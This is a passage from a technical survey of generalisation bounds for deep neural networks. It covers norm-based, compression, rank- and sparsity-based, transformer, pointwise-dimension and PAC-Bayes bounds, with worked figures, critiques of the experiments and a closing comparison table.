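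The same technique removes the factor of $L^{3/2}$ from the 2017 bound, but the resulting bound declines more slowly with $n$. Golowich and colleagues call their assumption on the norms "quite restrictive in practice". Their work is purely theoretical, so they give no values of the bound for networks trained on true or random labels.

### Stretching measured on the data

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, replaced the product of spectral norms with the lengths of the hidden layers' outputs and the norms of the Jacobians between layers, both measured on the training images. A Jacobian here is the matrix of derivatives of one layer's output with respect to an earlier layer's. In the earlier example of ten layers that undo each other, the product of spectral norms is 1,024, but no Jacobian between two layers has a norm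 above 2.

A proof by covering requires the network to be stable everywhere, and small Jacobians on the training images do not guarantee this. Wei and Ma add to the loss a penalty that rises to its maximum wherever a hidden layer or Jacobian exceeds a chosen limit. The combined loss is stable for every network in the class, and it equals the original loss on training images within the limits. The resulting bound grows polynomially with depth if the measured quantities stay small.

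In *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification via an All-Layer Margin* (2019), Wei and Ma simplified the argument with a new kind of margin. Suppose we may disturb the output of every layer at once, with a disturbance $\delta_i$ at layer $i$ measured relative to the length of that layer's input. The all-layer margin $m(x,y)$ is the smallest total disturbance $\sqrt{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}$ that makes the network misclassify $x$. For a network with no training errors, the main term of the bound on test error is, up to logarithms,

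$$\frac{\sum_iC_i}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{1}{m(x_j,y_j)^2}},$$

where $C_i$ measures the size of layer $i$'s weights. No product over layers appears. To first order, $m$ is proportional to the ordinary margin divided by the combined sensitivity of the output to each layer, so the normalisation takes place separately for each image. The spectrally normalised margin instead divides every image's margin by the same number.

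Wei and Ma also trained networks to have larger all-layer margins, and test accuracy improved. Unlike the 2017 comparison, this experiment changes a margin while keeping the true labels. But the training method works by perturbing the hidden layers, which might improve accuracy for reasons other than the larger margins.

The PAC-Bayes proof by Neyshabur and colleagues, which adds the same amount of random noise to every weight, can be repaired in a similar way. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lets the noise differ between weights. A *sensitivity matrix* describes how strongly the outputs respond to changes in each weight or combination of weights. The noise can be larger where the response is weak, which lowers the bound. Different assumptions about the matrix reproduce several earlier bounds as special cases.

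### Redundant weights

Trained networks often keep working after someone replaces their weight matrices with much simpler ones. Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, turned this into a bound by studying how noise passes through a network. Random noise spreads over all directions, most of which a trained layer barely stretches. The signal from a real image tends to line up with the few directions the layer stretches most. The noise therefore shrinks relative to the signal as both pass through the layers.

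They measure this with a *layer cushion*,

$$\mu_i=\min_x\frac{\lVert A_iz_{i-1}\rVert}{\lVert A_i\rVert_F\,\lVert z_{i-1}\rVert},$$

where $z_{i-1}$ is the input to layer $i$ on training image $x$. It is 1 if the layer has rank one and the signal lines up with it perfectly. For a 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix, which treats signal and noise alike, it is 0.03.

A layer with a large cushion tolerates a crude approximation. Arora, Ge and colleagues project each weight matrix onto a limited number of random matrices and store only the resulting coefficients. The error behaves like random noise, so later layers suppress it. Counting the stored coefficients gives a complexity term of order

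$$\sqrt{\frac{c^2L^2\max_x\lVert F_A(x)\rVert^2}{\gamma^2n}\sum_i\frac{1}{\mu_i^2\,\mu_{i\to}^2}},$$

where $\mu_{i\to}$ is a similar cushion for the passage from layer $i$ to later layers and $c$ measures how much the ReLUs shrink the signal. The product of norms has gone. In its place is the length of the network's output divided by the margin, which does not change when someone rescales a layer.

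This term was orders of magnitude smaller than earlier norm-based bounds for a VGG-19 (a 19-layer convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, ignoring constants and factors of depth in all of them. The researchers also included an AlexNet trained on shuffled labels. However, like the compression bounds in the previous section, the guarantee covers only the compressed network.

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, proved a bound for the trained network itself that benefits from weight matrices of low rank. They split each matrix in two at a threshold. The part with the large singular values has low rank, so few parameters describe it, and they cover it by counting those parameters. The rest has a small norm, and they cover it with the kind of norm-based argument used in 2017. The best threshold depends on an exponent $p_i$ between 0 and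 2, which anyone may choose for each layer *after* training. Apart from logarithms and powers of $L$ and $1/\gamma$, the main term is

$$\sqrt{\frac Ln\sum_i\Big(B\prod_j\lVert A_j\rVert_\sigma\Big)^{\frac{2p_i}{p_i+2}}\,r_i^{\frac{2}{p_i+2}}\,(h_i+h_{i-1})^{1+\frac{p_i}{p_i+2}}}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the width of layer $i$, and $r_i$ is a soft version of the layer's rank. To be exact, $r_i$ is the sum of $(s_k/s_1)^{p_i}$ over the layer's singular values $s_k$, where $s_1$ is the largest. Singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.01 give a soft rank of 3 at $p_i=0$ and 1.51 at $p_i=1$.

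The exponents $p_i$ determine how much the product of spectral norms matters. If $B$ times the product is $10^{10}$, it contributes a factor of $10^5$ with every $p_i=2$, about 8 with every $p_i=0.2$, and only logarithmic factors with every $p_i=0$. At $p_i=0$ the bound depends on $L\sum_i(h_i+h_{i-1})\,\text{rank}(A_i)$. For eight layers of width 512 and rank 20, with an input of the same width, this is 1.3 million, compared with 16.8 million for a bound based on the number of weights. With 50,000 images, the main term is still 5.1, so the bound is vacuous.

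Ledent and colleagues also adapt Wei and Ma's method to replace the norms of the earlier layers with the lengths of the hidden layers' outputs on the training images.

Networks trained on true labels plausibly have layers of lower rank than networks trained on random labels. In the comparison described at the start, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found that random labels led to inner layers of much higher rank. A bound that grows with rank should therefore at least be larger for the network trained on random labels. The cause of the low rank is less clear. According to the theory that Ledent and colleagues cite, it results from weight decay in deep networks, but Bartlett and colleagues trained their AlexNets without weight decay.

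### Sparse connections and transformers

Nong and Ledent apply the same splitting method to individual weights. They separate each matrix into a few large entries and many small ones, count the large ones and bound the norm of the rest. If all the small entries are exactly zero, the complexity term is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac Ln\,(\text{number of non-zero weights})}.$$

The sparse bound is much lower than the rank-based bound for a full-rank diagonal matrix, which has very few non-zero entries, but much higher for a rank-one matrix with no zero entries.

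Nong and Ledent trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional layers and five fully connected layers, 400 to 1,000 units wide. Both the sparse and the rank-based bounds were well below one that counts all the weights. Two features of the experiment favour the sparse bound. The training loss included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, so the experiment does not show how sparse a network would be after ordinary training. The comparison also left out the logarithms. Even without them, an eight-layer network would need fewer than about 6,250 non-zero weights for the sparse bound to fall below 1 with 50,000 images. Nong and Ledent accept that their bounds are vacuous for large networks.

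Depth causes the same problem in transformers, the networks behind most language models. Each layer has an operation called attention, which lets every token (a word or part of a word) use information from the others. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) uses the splitting method to derive a bound for a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no skip connections. If all weight matrices are $N$ by $N$ with rank at most $r$, the bound's leading factor is $\sqrt{rLN}$. An earlier norm-based bound has $C^LL^{3/2}\sqrt{rN}$ in the same case, where $C$ limits how much one layer can enlarge an error. With 12 layers and $C=2$, the factor multiplying $\sqrt{rN}$ is about 170,000 in the earlier bound and 3.5 in the new one.

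Sakai and Imaizumi computed the bound's leading factors from the weights of released BERT models of various sizes. BERT is an early language transformer whose design differs from the one in the theorem, so these factors are only proxies for the bound. They grew more slowly with depth and width than the proxies for the earlier bound. But the best exponent was $p=0$ for every matrix in every model, so in practice the new bound reduced to a parameter count adjusted for rank. Sakai and Imaizumi trained no networks, so they could not run a random-label test, and they expect the bound's absolute values to be vacuous.

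### Counting the directions that features use

The bound in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) relies on low rank in the features, meaning the signals that the training images produce at each layer, rather than in the weights.

The theory starts from a *pointwise dimension*. Fix a prior $\pi$ over networks before seeing the data, and let $\mathcal B(f,\epsilon)$ be the set of networks whose losses are within an average distance $\epsilon$ of those of the trained network $f$. The pointwise dimension is $\ln(1/\pi(\mathcal B(f,\epsilon)))$. For losses between 0 and 1, with high probability every network satisfies

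$$\text{generalisation gap}\;\le\;C\left(\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal B(f,\epsilon))}}{n}}\right)$$

for the best choice of $\epsilon$, plus a small term for an unlucky sample. This extends the compression bound in the previous section, which used the prior probability of a single classifier. A single setting of real-valued weights normally has prior probability zero, but a neighbourhood of networks that behave almost alike does not.

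To estimate the size of this neighbourhood for a deep network, Li and Xu change the weights one layer at a time. Let $Z_{i-1}$ be the matrix whose columns are the inputs to layer $i$ on the training images. Changing $A_i$ to $A_i'$ changes the layer's signals by

$$(A_i'-A_i)Z_{i-1}$$

before the ReLU, and the later layers can enlarge this by at most a local stretching factor $M_i$. A change in the weights has no effect if it lies entirely in directions that no training image uses. If the inputs to a layer with 4,096 input coordinates all lie in the same 12-dimensional space, only 12 numbers per unit affect the outputs on the training set.

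In practice the features have many weak directions and not exactly zero ones. Let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues of $Z_{i-1}Z_{i-1}^\top$ and $R$ a measure of the length of the weight vector. The *effective dimension* of the layer is

$$d_i=\frac12\sum_k\ln\frac{8LM_i^2R^2\lambda_k}{n\epsilon^2},$$

where the sum includes only the directions strong enough to matter at the precision $\epsilon$. Adding up the layers gives what Li and Xu call the *Riemannian dimension*, roughly

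$$D=\sum_i(h_i+h_{i-1})\,d_i.$$

The $h_i$ term covers the weights in the directions that the features use. The $h_{i-1}$ term is needed because the prior must be fixed before those directions are known, so it has to allow for any possible choice of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer whose features use 12 directions, $(h_i+h_{i-1})\times12$ is about 98,000, while the layer has 16.8 million weights.

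The stretching factor $M_i$ appears only inside a logarithm. If the later layers could enlarge an error by a factor of $10^{10}$, this would add about 23 to $d_i$ for each direction, whereas it would multiply a norm-based bound by $10^{10}$. Replacing each logarithm with its argument, which is always larger, gives a bound that again contains a product of spectral norms.

Li and Xu illustrate the difference with a network that has a single weight of 1, inputs of size $e^t$ and about $e^{4t}$ training examples. Their bound is of order $\sqrt t\,e^{-2t}$ and the spectral one is of order $e^{-t}$, so the ratio between them grows exponentially with $t$. I don't find this example very telling, because a bound that counts parameters and puts norms inside logarithms also gives $\sqrt t\,e^{-2t}$ for this one-parameter network. Their real advance over parameter counting is to use the features' effective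 dimension instead of the full width.

The bound is also difficult to compute. Li and Xu prove one theorem without extra conditions, but it uses the features of new images as well as training images, and nobody can observe the features of all new images. Their second theorem, which they use in their experiments, uses only the training features. It assumes that, for every network within the permitted weights, new images produce no strong features in directions that the training images barely use. Li and Xu leave open whether this assumption follows from simpler properties of the features.

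The bound is nearly vacuous in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, even though the theory is presented as going beyond uniform convergence. Reversing the noise in the training set leaves the eigenvalues of the data matrix unchanged, so the bound has the same value on the reversed set as on the original. The bound also holds in both directions, because one can apply the theorem to 1 minus the loss. The argument in the previous section therefore applies to this bound too.

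### What the pointwise experiments show

Li and Xu trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST, varying the width of the last seven from 64 to 4,096. They also trained ResNets with 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10. The table lists some of their results, with $\sqrt{D/n}$ added to show the scale of the resulting bound before constants.

| Network | Generalisation gap | Weights | Riemannian dimension $D$ | $\sqrt{D/n}$ |
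|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 2.05% | 6.0 million | 64.3 million | 33 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 1.86% | 8.4 million | 53.2 million | 30 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 2.10% | 114.9 million | 48.0 million | 28 |
| ResNet-20 | 7.52% | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 13 |
| ResNet-56 | 6.37% | 0.85 million | 5.2 million | 10 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.76% | 1.72 million | 2.6 million | 7 |

All these values are vacuous, though far smaller than those of the 2017 bound, which ranged from about $2\times10^{15}$ to $1.5\times10^{16}$ on the MNIST networks. The Riemannian dimension exceeds the number of weights in every network except the widest. But a rigorous parameter-counting bound also includes depth and logarithmic factors, and Li and Xu's measure is well below the VC dimension once these factors are included.

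$D$ falls as the networks grow, which avoids one of the main failures of norm-based bounds, at least for these two kinds of network. In the widest MNIST network, the inputs to the last seven weight layers have 4,096 dimensions, but their effective rank, the number of significant directions, is between 12 and 59. The Riemannian dimension also drops sharply during training.

It is less clear whether $D$ tracks the generalisation gap. Over all seven MNIST widths, Kendall's $\tau$ with the gap is 0.05 for $D$, no better than chance, and 0.24 for the 2017 bound. The gaps differ by at most 0.55 percentage points, so neither figure means much. For the six ResNets, $\tau$ is 0.73 for $D$, but predicting a smaller gap for a deeper network gives 0.87.

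The ResNet values also have problems. To save memory, Li and Xu replaced each large feature matrix with a random sketch of at most an eighth of its dimension. Every effective rank they list for ResNet-20 equals that maximum, such as 384 out of 3,072 at the input, so the true ranks could be up to eight times higher. For ResNet-110, most of the listed ranks are zero, even at the input. Taken literally, a rank of zero at the input means that replacing the first layer's weights with any others of the permitted size would change the outputs by less than $\epsilon$. This is implausible for a working network unless $\epsilon$ is very large.

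Batch normalisation may be part of the reason. Li and Xu treated the ResNets as plain feed-forward networks in this calculation and did not describe merging the normalisation into the weights. If they skipped this step, weight decay could have made the estimated $M_i$ too small.

The experiments do not include random labels. Since $D$ depends on learned features, it could well be larger for random labels, but confirming this would require comparing true and random labels on a single architecture. The experiments also keep the number of training images fixed, so they cannot show whether the bound falls as the training set grows, which the norm-based bounds failed to do.

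### A non-vacuous bound for a randomised network

Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 PAC-Bayes bound was informative for true labels and vacuous for random ones. They used 55,000 training images from MNIST, grouped into two classes, the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9. One of their networks had a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 470,000 weights.

They first trained the network with SGD. Then they replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution and adjusted its mean and variance to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights. The optimisation widens each weight's distribution as far as it can without raising the training error too much, which keeps the KL divergence from the prior low.

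If $\hat e$ is the average training error of the random networks and $e$ their average test error, the bound has the form

$$\hat e\ln\frac{\hat e}{e}+(1-\hat e)\ln\frac{1-\hat e}{1-e}\;\le\;\frac{\text{KL divergence}+\text{a small term}}{n}.$$

For true labels, the KL divergence was 5,144 and the training error was 2.8%. The right-hand side of the inequality is then about 0.094, and the largest $e$ that satisfies it is 0.161, so the bound on test error was 16.1%. The measured test error of the random networks was 3.4%. For random labels, the KL divergence was 201,131, about 39 times larger, and the bound was 1.352.

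Most of this success comes from optimising the bound for one particular network. Dziugaite and Roy also measured how the random networks performed on the training images, so they did not need to estimate worst-case stretching.

The guarantee applies to a classifier that has had a second round of training and draws new weights at random for each prediction, not to the original network found by SGD. That classifier's test error was almost twice the original network's 1.8%. The task was also much easier than CIFAR-10. The bound is a number computed by optimisation, not a formula in terms of margins or norms, so we can learn little from it about which property of the weights makes the difference.

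Ledent and colleagues describe a later norm-based PAC-Bayes bound for two-layer networks that is non-vacuous in various cases. It uses Frobenius norms without an extra factor of width. It too replaces the training error with an average over random weights, and it covers only two smooth activation functions, not ReLUs.

The table sets the main attempts side by side. A dash means that it gives no value.

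| Bound | Weakness addressed | Network it applies to | Measured on true labels | Measured on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues | Growth with depth and width | Trained | – | – |
| Wei and Ma | Worst-case stretching | Trained | – | – |
| Arora, Ge and colleagues | Redundant weights | Compressed | Orders of magnitude below earlier norm bounds | AlexNet included, no value |
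| Ledent and colleagues | Low rank ignored | Trained | Below parameter counting on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Nong and Ledent | Near-zero weights counted in full | Trained | Below parameter counting on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Sakai and Imaizumi | Growth with depth in transformers | Simplified transformer | Relative growth only | – |
| Li and Xu | Unused feature directions | Trained, under an unproved condition | 7 to 33, before constants | – |
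| Dziugaite and Roy | Worst-case analysis of fixed weights | Randomised | 0.161 | 1.352 |
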